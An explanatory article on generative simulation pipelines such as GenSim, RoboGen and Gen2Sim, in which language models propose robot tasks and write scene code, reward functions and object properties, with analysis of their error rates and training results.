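# Generative simulation pipelines that turn language-model task proposals into robot training and test environments

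## What is a generative simulation pipeline?

A generative simulation pipeline uses a language model to invent tasks for a robot and to help build the simulated environments where the robot practises them. The model proposes a task in words, such as opening a microwave, and writes or chooses much of what a simulator needs to set it up. A learning algorithm or a motion planner then finds a way to do the task. The language model, with the prompts, tools and filters around it, is the generator. Researchers built the first such systems in 2023 to get more, and more varied, robot training data than people could prepare by hand. Other groups have since used the same methods to test robots that are already trained.

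### The parts of a simulated task

A physics simulator is a program that stores a description of some objects and computes, in small time steps, how they move and collide under gravity, friction and the forces from a robot's motors. It can also render what the robot's camera would see. A simulated robot can fail many times without breaking anything, and a laboratory can run many copies of the simulation at once. But both the physics and the images are approximations, so a robot that does well in simulation may do worse on a real kitchen counter. Roboticists call this difference in performance the sim-to-real gap.

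The robot learns a policy, which is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. Some policies can perform only a single movement. Others are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAs as starting from a network already trained on pictures and text. Further training on recordings of robots in motion then connects the network's knowledge of objects and words to the movements of a robot arm.

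*Gen2Sim* (Katara, Xian and Fragkiadaki, 2023) uses a microwave door in its prompts to show a language model what the code for a task looks like. The microwave is an asset, a 3D object model with the physical properties a simulator needs. Its description, in a common file format called URDF, lists a body, a door, a handle and the joints that connect them. The door turns on a hinge whose position runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). A scene might have the microwave in front of a robot arm and a cup beside it, with a size and position specified for both and the door at 0. A task combines a scene, or a range of similar scenes, with an instruction ("open the door of the microwave") and a success check, the code or model that determines whether a run completed the task.

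Training needs one thing more, some signal that tells the policy how to improve. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, that signal comes from a reward function, a piece of code that scores every step of the simulation. For the microwave door the score is

r = q − d

where q is the position of the hinge and d is the distance from the robot's gripper to the handle. With the door shut and the gripper half a metre away, the robot scores −0.5. It scores 0 on reaching the handle, and up to 1 as it swings the door open. The term d is there because a robot that waves its arm about at random will almost never open a microwave, and without some credit for getting closer it would have nothing to learn from.

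The success check only tests whether q is within a small tolerance of the hinge's upper limit, so it can disagree with the reward. If a robot opens the door fully and then moves its gripper back half a metre, its reward drops from 1 to 0.5 even though it has succeeded. A robot that keeps holding the handle of a half-open door also gets 0.5 at every step, but it has failed.

Besides reinforcement learning, a policy can learn by imitating demonstrations, which are recorded runs that complete the task. These recordings are the training signal, and a person or program has to produce them.

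### What people built by hand

Before 2023, people made nearly all of this themselves. Zhou (2024), in *A Generative Paradigm for Building Generalist Robots*, lists the work as designing tasks, assets, environments, training supervision and evaluation metrics. Practice does not reduce this work much. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) point out in *GENSIM* that for each new task, the designer must specify how the objects relate and the order of the steps, then make sure a robot can do it.

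The collections stayed small as a result. Wang and colleagues started from the ten human-written tasks in Ravens, a benchmark of tabletop pushing and pick-and-place. *RoboGen* (2023), which describes another early pipeline, lists 50 tasks in Meta-World, 100 in BEHAVIOR-100 and 106 in RLBench, all widely used benchmarks. A successor to BEHAVIOR-100 covered 1,000 everyday activities, but a typical benchmark had between ten and about a hundred tasks.

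Scenes were easier to multiply. ProcTHOR, a 2022 system, generates furnished interiors from hard-coded rules. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *HOLODECK* that these rules cover only four kinds of room: bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. To add another kind, people would have to write new rules. Wang and colleagues identify a deeper limitation in earlier data generation in general. It varied the objects and their positions but kept the tasks the same, so a robot trained to find a mug in ten thousand different kitchens would not learn to wipe a table.

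Collecting training data on real robots was also slow. *Towards Generalist Robots* (Xian, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) cites RT-1, a policy whose builders spent 17 months gathering demonstrations with 13 robots and ended with a model capable only of basic pick-and-place. Videos of people doing housework are plentiful, but translating the motion of a human hand into commands for a gripper remains hard. Recorded motion also leaves out part of the skill. Wiping a table requires a robot to keep adjusting to what it sees and feels, and a robot that only replays a path cannot recover when the cloth snags.

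### The proposal of 2023

In a position paper of May 2023, Xian and colleagues proposed a way round these obstacles and named it generative simulation, a term they credit to Chuang Gan. Policies trained in simulation had mastered difficult movements, but each was confined to a narrow task, partly because nobody had a way to produce tasks and scenes in large numbers. Foundation models, the large networks trained on text and images from the internet, could describe any number of tasks and scenes but could not control a robot arm. The paper proposed using these models "to the greatest extent of their capabilities, but not further". They would supply the tasks, scenes and training signals, the simulator would supply the physics, and reinforcement learning or trajectory optimisation (a numerical search for a good motion) would find the motor skill.

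The paper illustrates the process by asking GPT-4 how a household robot should clean a dirty kitchen. GPT-4 listed five chores, including sweeping the floor, which it broke into eight steps. For the step "grasp broom handle", it named nine things likely to be in the room, including the floor, cabinets and sink. It then gave each a position in a kitchen four metres square and turned the positions into simulator commands. The 3D models would come from a generative model or an existing collection, and the language model would choose suitable physical properties for them. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the code for a reward function.

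Xian and colleagues ran no experiments on this pipeline, and they present the examples as first attempts made without prompt tuning. The examples contain mistakes. GPT-4 described the dustpan as hanging on the wall, yet placed it at height zero, half a metre from the nearest wall. Its reward for grasping the broom is given in full when the gripper is within 0.01 of the broom's position and the broom lies between the fingers, but the code doesn't require the fingers to close. To catch mistakes like the misplaced dustpan, Xian and colleagues suggest rendering the scene and asking the model whether it looks plausible. They also suggest training a policy on each small task and discarding the tasks on which the policy does badly. That filter would miss the faulty broom reward, since a policy could earn a perfect score without ever holding the broom.

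The plan also rests on three assumptions that Xian and colleagues state. The first is that a simulator can handle many materials and many kinds of sensing, which no single simulator yet did. The second is that a robot can learn short movements once a model has divided a chore into small enough steps. The third is that the resulting skills will transfer to real hardware. They argue that if simulated scenes are realistic and varied enough, the real world becomes just one more variation. This holds only if the scenes vary in the properties that affect the task. Training on microwaves of many colours, for example, does not prepare a robot for one with a stiff hinge.

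Two of the 2023 systems, Gen2Sim and RoboGen, took up the proposal directly. Katara and colleagues, whose team includes Xian, present Gen2Sim as its first realisation, and *RoboGen* cites it. The RoboGen paper also gives the clearest reason for dividing the work this way, which is that the data foundation models learn from contain little about dynamics, actuation and physical interaction. A model can learn from recipes that soup goes into a bowl before the bowl goes into the microwave, but it has no comparable source for learning how much torque a wrist needs to lift the bowl without spilling.

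That reason has since weakened. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model released by OpenAI in September 2026, can control a robot arm directly from camera images without task-specific training. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 22.48% of runs on average, compared with 19.34% for the strongest specially trained policy in the comparison. Foundation models therefore now have some of the motor skill they were thought to lack. But GPT-6 Astra still failed in more than three-quarters of runs, and Qin and colleagues add that such models are slow and expensive to run on a robot, so the division of labour proposed in 2023 still makes practical sense.

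### What the language model writes

A complete pipeline has to supply the task text, the assets, the scene layout, a training signal and a success check. None of the four best-known systems of 2023 has the language model write all five.

| What the pipeline needs | GenSim, by Wang and colleagues | *RoboGen* | Gen2Sim, by Katara and colleagues | Holodeck, by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
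| Task text | Language model | Language model | Language model | None |
| Assets | Fixed list | Mostly retrieved from existing collections | Image model makes the shapes and language model gives size and mass; also existing collections | Retrieved from a library to fit the language model's descriptions |
| Scene layout | Language model, as code | Language model gives sizes, positions and joint states | Random sampling of assets | Language model gives floor plan and spatial relations; a solver places the objects |
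| Training signal | Language model writes goals; benchmark code turns them into demonstrations | Language model writes reward functions | Language model writes reward functions | None |
| Success check | The Ravens scoring rule, applied to the language model's goals | A person watching videos of the learned skill | Code returned along with the reward, as in the microwave example | None |

Unlike the other pipelines compared here, Holodeck generates environments but not tasks. Given a phrase such as "apartment for a researcher with a cat", it produces a furnished apartment, and the user must decide what a robot should do there. Yang and colleagues used its scenes to train agents to find named objects, a task they chose themselves. The comparison includes Holodeck because layout is one of the five things every pipeline needs.

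The three systems differ most in the bottom row. GenSim takes its scoring rule from a human-written benchmark. Gen2Sim has the language model generate the check and the reward together, so one misunderstanding of the task can spoil both. In the RoboGen experiments, a person decided whether the robot had learned the skill, which is probably the most trustworthy of the three methods and certainly the hardest to scale up.

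### Training a policy and testing one

Long before language models, researchers used simulation both to train policies and to verify how a system behaves. *ReGen* (2025), which describes a generative simulator, notes that verification has its own research community. Current surveys still distinguish the two uses. Qin and colleagues treat task generation and benchmarking as separate jobs, while Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, count generated scenes and task definitions as programs that can build either a training world or a test world.

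The same simulated microwave can appear in both training and test environments, but it serves a different purpose in each. Training aims to produce a good policy, so developers can discard generated tasks that look wrong and judge the rest by how well the robot performs afterwards. In testing, the policy is already fixed, and the aim is to learn something about it, for instance that the robot cannot open a microwave when a cup stands close to the door. If the generator has placed the cup where it blocks the door, that conclusion is false because the scene caused the failure.

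## How does GenSim get a language model to write a task as code?

In GenSim, a task is a short Python program that places objects on a simulated table and records where each one should end up, along with an instruction in words. Wang and colleagues built the pipeline in 2023 around GPT-4 and Ravens, a tabletop benchmark whose robot can only push objects or pick them up and put them down. Because of this restriction, every action consists of two gripper positions, a start and an end, so a program that names an object and a destination contains almost everything a scripted robot needs. Nobody has to write a reward function or train a policy to find out whether the task is possible.

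### From a description to a place in the library

GPT-4 first describes a task without writing any code. Its prompt contains the available assets, some good tasks, the names of tasks it has already proposed, and some bad proposals with the reasons they are bad, such as overlap with an existing task. The prompt ends with rules that forbid assets outside the list and require a definite number, shape and colour for each object. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1 at this stage so that the proposals vary, and to 0 for writing code.

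The model's answer consists of a name, a one-sentence description and a list of asset files. The description and the asset list may not match. For the task build-car, GPT-4 described a simple car made of blocks and cylinders but listed a block and a ball as the assets.

GPT-4 next picks four existing programs to work from. For an arch made of coloured blocks, it picked the programs for a tower, a stacking task, another arch and a task of inserting blocks into fixtures. The code for these programs goes into the next prompt, and GPT-4 writes the new task in the same format. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a summary of the benchmark's functions and an "error book" of mistakes from earlier programs, such as blocks too large to stack. This made the code for difficult tasks more reliable but cost more.

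Most of the resulting program is a function called reset, which sets up the scene at the start of each run. In color-ordered-insertion, one of the tasks GPT-4 wrote, reset places four fixtures at random positions on the table, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. Each has an L-shaped hole. It then scatters four L-shaped blocks in the same colours. Finally, a loop adds one goal per block, which specifies

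- the object to move,
- the target, here the position and rotation of the fixture with the same colour,
- a grid showing which objects may go to which targets (a single 1 in this case, since only one block fits the goal),
- the reward, here 1/4, so that four correct insertions add up to 1,
- the instruction for that step.

Reset draws new object positions each time, so one program can produce any number of scenes. Wang and colleagues therefore define a task by its code rather than by a particular arrangement of objects.

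The code in this example only loosely matches the words. GPT-4 created a variable that numbers the colours but never used it, so the "specific order" in the description is only the order in which the loop adds goals. The first instruction is to put the red L-shaped block in the L-shaped hole, although the table has four such holes. A policy that hasn't been trained on this task would have to guess which hole was meant. Demonstrations can teach a policy that the colours always match, and one trained on this task succeeded 93% of the time.

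GenSim then runs the program. Python catches syntax errors, and loading the scene exposes other faults, such as a reference to a missing asset file. If the scene loads, a scripted program called an oracle works through the goals, moving each object to its target. An oracle run that earns the full reward is a reference solution, which shows that the task can be done and serves as a demonstration for a policy to imitate.

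A task that gets this far goes to three critics, each a separate call to the language model at temperature 0.5. Each critic receives the description, the code and the list of existing tasks, and judges whether the task is interesting enough to add and whether the code matches the description. GenSim adds the task only if the critics agree. Wang and colleagues give two of the votes on a proposal called color-coordinated-insertion-rearrange, in which the robot was supposed to move L-shaped blocks between fixtures until the colours ran from left to right in a set order. One critic rejected it as nearly the same as color-ordered-insertion. The other pointed out that the code placed the fixtures at random and never checked which was on the left.

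The library started with the ten human-written tasks from Ravens. Accepted tasks join it, and later proposals can draw on them. GPT-4 produced 120 tasks through this loop, which Wang and colleagues call the exploratory mode. In the goal-directed mode, a user names a target task and the model proposes simpler tasks that would help a policy learn it. The researchers also used this mode to compare how well language models write task code. They gave each model held-out task names, such as build-pyramid-in-zone, and had it write every task three times.

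### What the pass rates measure

Wang and colleagues grade the programs with three pass rates. A program is "syntax-correct" if Python can parse it and the answer has the right format. It is "runtime-verified" if it also runs without errors, and "task completed" if the oracle then succeeds.

On these measures, asking the model to describe a task first and then code it worked better than asking for both in one prompt. Including example programs from the library also helped. GPT-4 wrote the best code of the models tested. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned weaker models, continuing their training on the code for about a hundred of GPT-4's tasks. Before fine-tuning, Meta's open model Code Llama gave useless answers, often copying the example program from the prompt. Afterwards, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

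The fine-tuned models learned the format of a task more reliably than its content. For example, a fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote a program with the instruction to put a cylinder into the red container. But the code excludes red from the possible colours of the three containers, and it counts placing the cylinder in any of them as correct.

None of the pass rates would reveal such an error. A valid task must be achievable, with an instruction that matches its scene and an accurate success check. The oracle follows the goals in the code and never uses the instruction, so its success shows only that the coded goals are achievable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of the GPT-4 programs they print is an example. In four-corner-pyramid-challenge, the instruction calls for a pyramid in each zone with red, blue, green and yellow blocks in sequence from bottom to top. The targets in the code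 put red, blue and green side by side on the table, with a yellow block on top. An oracle that builds this gets a full score even though the result doesn't match the instruction.

The "task completed" rate can be wrong in both directions. *FactorSim* (Sun, Harini and colleagues, 2024) tested its own generator against GenSim's prompts on 50 GenSim tasks, counting a task as completed if the oracle collected 99% of the reward in at least half its attempts. A program for "build a wheel" could pass even if the arranged blocks looked nothing like a wheel. A good program for filling a ball pit often failed because the balls rolled out of the oracle's view. *FactorSim* therefore added a "human pass rate", for which people compared each working program with its prompt.

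### Common errors and the human check

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe the kinds of bad task that GPT-4 kept producing. Some were the same task under a new name. For example, color-sequenced-block-insertion, put-block-in-bowl and color-coordinated-ball-insertion-in-bowls all amount to putting coloured objects into coloured bowls. In others, the instruction did not match the code. The steps in color-coordinated-cylinder-stand-in-line are to put each cylinder on the stand of its own colour, but the code rewards stacking as many cylinders as possible on the same block.

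GPT-4 also proposed actions the robot cannot perform. In ball-in-container, the robot must lift a ball over a wall of boxes with a spatula, which in Ravens is a tool for pushing. Descriptions could include things that were never built, such as the "obstacle course" in the name of a task about putting balls into bowls. The collection was also unbalanced, with many colour-matching tasks and few involving rope or piles of small objects. New proposals draw on the library, so common kinds of task became more common. Wang and colleagues saw this most when they turned the critics off.

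In an outside evaluation, *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) also judged GenSim's range narrow because it only produces pick-and-place tasks on a table. They compared the diversity of task descriptions from three pipelines by measuring text similarity. The results give their judgement little support, since GenSim was the least diverse of the three under one of the four language models they used and the most diverse under another. *RoboGen*, a contemporary of GenSim, lists 106 tasks of its own and 70 for GenSim.

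Because automatic checks let bad tasks through, a person makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues timed three people with different amounts of simulation experience as they reviewed 30 generated tasks. The reviewers usually watched a video of the demonstration and judged whether the robot's actions matched the instruction, without reading the code. They took an average of 13, 5 and 17 seconds per task and accepted 80%, 63% and 41% of the tasks, respectively.

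Wang and colleagues report that reviewers spent about 10 seconds on each task and accepted more than half, on average, but one reviewer accepted nearly twice as many tasks as another. This may be partly because they had different standards for what makes a task interesting, but it leaves no firm figure for how many of GPT-4's tasks were valid. A video also doesn't show every fault. In color-ordered-insertion, the oracle puts the red block into the red fixture, and a viewer could easily miss that the instruction never specified which hole to use.

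### Did the generated tasks make better policies?

The tasks were meant for training policies, and a policy can benefit from a task that has flaws. Wang and colleagues used CLIPort, an existing network that predicts where to pick and where to place from an overhead view of the table and an instruction. Trained on 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in an average of 75.8% of attempts across ten of GPT-4's tasks, close to its 76.6% on human-written tasks. Scores on individual tasks ranged from 99% for inserting coloured spheres to 28% for pushing piles along a line.

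Generated tasks also helped with the original benchmark. When the policy had only a few demonstrations of a human-written task, such as five, adding related tasks written by GPT-4 improved its performance by more than 50%. Policies scored roughly 40% on tasks they had never trained on. Wang and colleagues chose these tasks for their code's similarity to that of other tasks, rather than at random, so the result shows transfer between tasks with similar code.

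The most important experiment used a real robot arm with a suction gripper. Wang and colleagues first trained policies in simulation, then adapted them with 10 to 25 real demonstrations for each of 12 tasks. They tried each task ten times.

| Training in simulation | Adaptation with real data | Successes in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 (0%) |
| None | Yes | 33 (27.5%) |
| Human-written tasks | Yes | 47 (39.2%) |
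| 50 generated tasks | Yes | 56 (46.7%) |
| 70 generated tasks | Yes | 75 (62.5%) |

The policy trained on 70 generated tasks did at least as well as the one trained on human-written tasks in all 12 cases, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck. The 50-task policy led by only nine successes, which could easily be chance. Gains were smaller where the real objects were least like the simulated ones. In place-bread, the best policy succeeded three times out of ten, compared with two for a policy with no simulated training.

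This comparison supports the claim that more simulated tasks help, even when a language model writes them. Nobody wrote 70 tasks by hand for comparison, so the effect of the number of tasks cannot be separated from the effect of who wrote them. Tasks written by a person might each have been better, but they would have taken much longer to write. Wang and colleagues do not establish how much mismatched instructions harm a policy. They suspect that the harm appears mainly when one policy learns many tasks, since a policy with a single task can ignore the instructions. The 0% in the first row means that simulated training did not help on the real arm until the policy had seen real data.

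Chen and colleagues were less successful with GenSim's tasks. They divided the tasks into four groups and trained a different kind of policy, Diffusion Policy, on 40 demonstrations. When they changed the colours and starting positions, the average reward was between 0.08 and 0.32, where 1 means success. Policies trained on tasks from the other two pipelines scored zero. Chen and colleagues did not tune the policy for any of the pipelines, and they used far fewer demonstrations than Wang and colleagues, so the low scores reflect the training as much as the tasks. Still, the scores suggest that CLIPort's good results depend partly on its being designed for picking and placing.

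### GenSim2

*GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the pipeline to articulated objects, which have joints. These include laptops and drawers, which a robot can't open by moving an object from one spot to another. The paper also added chores with several steps, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it again. Half of the 100 tasks it generated have several steps.

Producing demonstrations was the hard part, because the oracle from Ravens could no longer do it. GenSim2 replaces the oracle with a motion planner that works from keypoints, which are a few marked positions on each object, such as the edge of a box lid. After the language model has written the task code, the pipeline renders the scene and gives the image and keypoints to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V writes constraints on where the gripper should make contact. The planner finds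 a gripper position that satisfies them, and GPT-4V adds the movements that follow, such as swinging the lid upwards. Because the constraints refer to parts of the object rather than fixed coordinates, the same solution works for boxes of different shapes. For tasks that are hard to describe with constraints, GenSim2 can instead use reinforcement learning with a reward function written by the language model.

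Hua and colleagues measured how often the pipeline ran without errors and how often it solved the task it had generated. They built longer tasks either by combining existing short ones or by having a model break a new chore into steps. For the second method, they compared GPT-4 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Generator and type of task | Ran without error | Solved the task |
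|---|---|---|
| GenSim2, single step | 94% | 78% |
| RoboGen, single step | 94% | 58% |
| GenSim2, several steps, combined from existing tasks | 100% | 68% |
| GenSim2, several steps, broken down by GPT-4 | 83% | 54% |
| GenSim2, several steps, broken down by o1 | 87% | 60% |
| RoboGen, several steps | 76% | 43% |

Solutions were markedly worse when the model received only text, without the images. Reasoning before answering also helped. But a planner can solve a task whose instruction does not fit it, and neither "solved" nor GenSim's "task completed" rules out this mismatch.

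People still marked the keypoints, which took about eight seconds per task, and helped reject bad solutions. Hua and colleagues tried using GPT-4V to reject bad solutions, but it sometimes gave irrelevant answers about the simulated images. Three users took about two and a half to five minutes to create a task with GenSim2, mostly spent waiting for the model, compared with eight to thirteen minutes by hand.

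Hua and colleagues also designed a policy to narrow the sim-to-real gap. It takes in the scene as a point cloud, a set of points in space computed from depth cameras, and ignores colour, which simulators reproduce poorly. On eight real tasks with laptops, safes, drawers and similar objects, it succeeded in 42.5% of trials when trained only on 100 simulated demonstrations per task, 36.3% when trained only on ten real demonstrations per task, and 57.5% when trained on both.

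With ten trials per task, the policies trained on simulated data alone and real data alone differed by five successes out of 80, too few to rank them. Combining the data produced a more convincing but uneven gain. The combined policy never opened the box, which the policy trained only in simulation had opened in five of ten trials. Still, 42.5% success without any real demonstrations is a large improvement on GenSim's 0%. That improvement cannot be credited to better task generation alone, because the policy, robot and tasks also changed. The experiment also did not include simulated tasks written by people, so it tests the value of simulated data more than the value of having a language model invent the tasks.

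### How current are these figures?

GenSim's results come from the 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, and GenSim2's come from GPT-4, GPT-4V and o1 in 2024. No one appears to have published new measurements of GenSim's pass rates with a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, which compared GenSim's prompts with FactorSim, a method that splits a description into steps and shows the model only the parts of the program relevant to each step. FactorSim produced more programs that ran and more that people judged faithful to the prompt.

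In 2024, Chen and colleagues also made new tasks with GenSim's released code. They found that the new scenes matched their descriptions better than the published ones did, which they attribute to progress in the underlying models. That evidence is weak because the models they used as judges agreed poorly with human ratings on GenSim's overhead images.

Recent results from a neighbouring field give some idea of how much language models have improved at writing simulator code since GenSim. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tests language models on writing rigid-body simulations for 50 mechanics problems, with no robot policy involved. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, wrote code that the solver could run 99.7% of the time and had an overall success rate of 91.4%. GPT-5.2 reached 98.9% and 86.0%. At least on problems of this kind,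 the programs now rarely fail to run, but they still simulate the wrong thing fairly often.

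## How do RoboGen and Gen2Sim turn a proposed task into a learned skill?

RoboGen and Gen2Sim have the robot learn movements in simulation. This lets them handle tasks such as opening a microwave, where the gripper has to keep hold of the door as it turns on its hinge. GenSim's scripted oracle can't do this, though it can carry a block from one place to another. In RoboGen and Gen2Sim, the language model writes a reward function instead of a list of goals, and a learning algorithm searches for movements that score well. RoboGen picks an object, generates a task for it and then builds a scene to suit the task, whereas Gen2Sim puts objects into a scene first and then prompts the language model for tasks a robot could do with them.

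### From a microwave to a bowl of soup

RoboGen begins by drawing an object at random from a list of household items. Without a random starting object, GPT-4 would tend to propose the same few tasks repeatedly. In the paper's main example, the object is a microwave. Its 3D model comes from PartNet-Mobility, a collection of household objects with working joints and labelled parts. The prompt includes the microwave's joint tree, which lists its parts and the joints that connect them, such as the hinges for the door and the timer knob.

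GPT-4 proposes a task called "heat up a bowl of soup", in which the robot puts the bowl in the microwave, closes the door and sets the timer. It also lists the relevant joints and the object that is still missing, the bowl of soup. The simulator does not model heat, and the bowl of soup is one solid shape, so nothing can spill. The robot only has to learn to put a bowl-shaped object in a box, shut the door and turn a knob, and a policy could do all of that with the bowl tipped on its side.

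GPT-4 next suggests a few more objects that might be nearby, so that the scene looks less bare. RoboGen searches for all of these in Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 3D models with labels of uneven quality, and takes the models whose labels best match each object's description. Because a label can be wrong, a vision-language model then captions a picture of each candidate, and GPT-4 uses the caption to decide whether the object suits the task. This check would reject a sports stadium labelled "bowl". It would probably miss a bowl modelled in one piece with its tray, since a short caption could describe both correctly even though the tray might not fit through the microwave door.

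The models also come in arbitrary sizes, so GPT-4 resizes each object. The sizes should be realistic and should leave the task possible, so the bowl should be narrower than the microwave's opening. GPT-4 also sets the starting position of the joints. For example, a door that the robot is supposed to open must start shut. Finally, GPT-4 gives each object a position. Some tasks need a particular arrangement, such as a document that starts inside a safe.

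GPT-4 is prompted to keep the objects from colliding, but a scene without collisions can still make the task impossible. For example, a microwave door 40 cm wide swings through the space up to 40 cm in front of the microwave. A heavy bowl 25 cm in front of the closed door touches nothing when the simulation starts, but it blocks the door as it opens. To avoid this, GPT-4 would have to work out the door's path from a list of joints and a few coordinates.

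### Learning one step at a time

RoboGen uses GPT-4 to divide the task into short steps. For the soup, the steps could be grasping the door, opening it, grasping the bowl, putting it inside, closing the door and turning the knob. GPT-4 then chooses one of three methods for each step.

- Motion planning computes a path to a known position without hitting anything. It suits steps such as reaching for the door.
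- Reinforcement learning suits steps with continuous contact, such as pulling the door open or turning the knob. GPT-4 writes a reward function for each of these steps.
- Trajectory optimisation suits soft materials such as dough, where the simulator can calculate how a small change in the motion would change the final shape.

People wrote the routine for grasping an object. It picks a random point on the surface of the object or part, plans a path that brings the gripper to face that point squarely, and moves the gripper forward until it makes contact. The simulated robot has a suction cup instead of fingers, which makes grasping much easier because it can attach to the flat front of a microwave door without needing a handle. A real robot with two fingers could not copy that movement.

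The steps have to follow on from one another, and a bad result in one can spoil the rest. RoboGen therefore runs reinforcement learning eight times for each learned step, keeps the end state with the highest reward, and starts the next step from there. The benefit can be large. Suppose that a single run has a one in four chance of success and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

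1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

The soup task has four steps that the robot must learn: opening the door, putting the bowl in, closing the door and turning the knob. The chance of learning all four would be 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, with one run per step and about 66% with eight runs per step.

This calculation assumes that the run with the highest reward is also a successful one, and whether that is true depends on the code GPT-4 wrote. If the reward for opening the door gives too much credit for staying near the handle, RoboGen may keep a state in which the door is barely open, and the robot must then learn to push a bowl through a narrow gap. Keeping only one end state also makes the later skills narrow, because the robot learns to put the bowl in only with the door at the angle where the best run left it.

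### How varied and how sound were RoboGen's tasks?

*RoboGen* compares the variety of its 106 generated tasks with that of GenSim's tasks and several human-made benchmarks, using both task descriptions and pictures of the scenes. Two scores compare the descriptions. The first, Self-BLEU, measures how many short runs of words a description shares with the others in its collection. The second uses a neural network to turn each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and measures how close the lists are. Self-BLEU treats "open the microwave door" and "pull the oven open" as fairly different because they share few words, but the network should recognise them as close. The pictures are also turned into numbers and compared. Lower scores mean more variety in every case, and by these measures RoboGen's tasks were at least as varied as those in the human-made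 benchmarks.

None of the scores measures variety in what the robot has to do. Opening a microwave beside a toaster and opening the same microwave beside a plant would give different pictures but need the same movement. RoboGen adds background objects to its scenes, which should lower its picture scores even if the tasks stay the same. GenSim's scenes all show the same table from the same kind of camera, so they look alike however much the tasks differ. The text scores are less sensitive to how the scenes look, but they depend on how each collection's writer phrased the descriptions.

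RoboGen's developers also checked 155 generated tasks by hand. They found 13 with a faulty scene and 6 with faulty training supervision (the steps or reward functions that GPT-4 wrote). A bowl too wide for the microwave would be a scene fault, and a supervision fault would be a reward for turning the timer knob all the way when the instruction asks for a short heating time. If no task had both kinds of fault, 19 of the 155, or about 12%, were faulty. This error rate matters more when the tasks are used for testing than for training.

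*RoboGen* also reports that the robot learned the skill in 69 tasks with an average success rate of 0.774. A person judged success from videos, assuming that the scene and supervision were correct, so the figure leaves out mistakes made earlier in the pipeline. Two of the 69 tasks, "Open Window Halfway" and "Unfold Chair", are also on the list of faulty tasks, so a success rate for a task does not show that the task was sound. If faults are about as common among the 69 tasks as among the 155, and equally common among successes and failures, roughly 68% of attempts ended with a correct skill for a correct task.

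Success rates also varied widely around the average. "Open Microwave Door", the first step of the soup task, had a success rate of only 0.25. Hua and colleagues measured lower success rates for RoboGen when they compared it with GenSim2, but they used different tasks and a different success criterion.

The RoboGen paper compares the full system with a version that uses only reinforcement learning on 12 tasks. Without the planner, the robot failed to learn most of them, probably because it seldom made useful contact with the object. The planner and the grasping routine create that contact before learning starts, so the robot only has to learn how to pull or turn. A good part of RoboGen's success thus comes from code that people wrote, and the experiment does not show how well GPT-4's reward functions would work without that code.

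### Gen2Sim builds an object from one picture

RoboGen takes most of its objects from existing collections. Gen2Sim can also make new ones, starting from a list by GPT-4 of kinds of object that a robot might handle, such as an avocado. It needs only a single picture to start making an object. The picture can be a photograph from the robot's surroundings, a web search result, or the output of an image generator.

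One picture shows only one side of an avocado, so the pipeline has to invent the rest. It uses Zero-1-to-3, an image model that receives a picture of an object and a change of camera angle and produces a plausible view from the new angle. Zero-1-to-3 is a diffusion model, which means that it learned to make pictures by removing random noise from them. Gen2Sim uses it as a judge of a rough 3D model, through a method called score distillation:

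1. Render the 3D model from a random angle to get an image I.
2. Add random noise ε to the image.
3. Give Zero-1-to-3 the noisy image, the original picture and the angle, and have it estimate the noise. Call the estimate ε̂.
4. Adjust the 3D model so that the difference between ε̂ and ε shrinks, then repeat from another angle.

If the render already looks like an avocado from that side, the image model can estimate the noise well and little needs to change. If the render has a dent where an avocado would be round, the estimate includes part of the dent as though it were noise. The difference then shows which pixels should change. With θ for the numbers that describe the 3D model's shape and colour, the gradient used for each update is

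∇L(θ) = E[ w(t) (ε̂ − ε) ∂I/∂θ ]

where w(t) is a weight that depends on the amount of noise, ∂I/∂θ describes how the image changes with the 3D model, and E means the average over many noise samples. For the angle of the original picture, Gen2Sim also compares the render with the picture directly.

The 3D model starts as a neural radiance field, a network that stores colour and density at each point in space. Gen2Sim then converts it into a mesh, the surface of small polygons that simulators use, and refines the mesh. Another image model can repaint the mesh to give several plausible versions of the same object. Katara and colleagues compare renders of their objects from four angles with those of two earlier methods, RealFusion and Make-It-3D. They judge their own shapes more plausible but give no numerical score. They do not check the shapes against real objects, although the mesh also determines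 where the gripper makes contact.

A mesh has no weight and no definite size. Gen2Sim asks GPT-4 for a plausible range of masses and dimensions for that kind of object, scales the mesh to fit, uses MeshLab to calculate how hard the object is to rotate, and stores everything in a URDF file. Katara and colleagues list GPT-4's answers for eight fruits and vegetables and call them reasonable. One can check these answers by treating each object as an ellipsoid and calculating its density from the middle of each range. The result should usually be close to the density of water, 1 gram per cubic centimetre, because most fresh produce is.

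| Object | Mass (g) | Length × width × height (cm) | Implied density (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado | 150–250 | 10–12 × 6–8 × 4–5 | 1.10 |
| Coconut | 600–800 | 10–15 × 8–12 × 8–12 | 1.07 |
| Papaya | 500–1,000 | 15–20 × 10–15 × 10–15 | 0.52 |
| Corn | 50–100 | 10–15 × 8–12 × 8–12 | 0.11 |

GPT-4's estimates for the avocado and the coconut are plausible, but it gives the corn the same dimensions as the coconut and about a ninth of the mass, which would make the corn roughly as dense as balsa wood. A real ear of corn is longer and only about 5 cm thick. Gen2Sim's robot is a Franka Panda arm, whose standard gripper opens to 8 cm. At nearly any size in GPT-4's range, the corn would be too wide to grip, and the robot could not learn to pick it up however long it trained.

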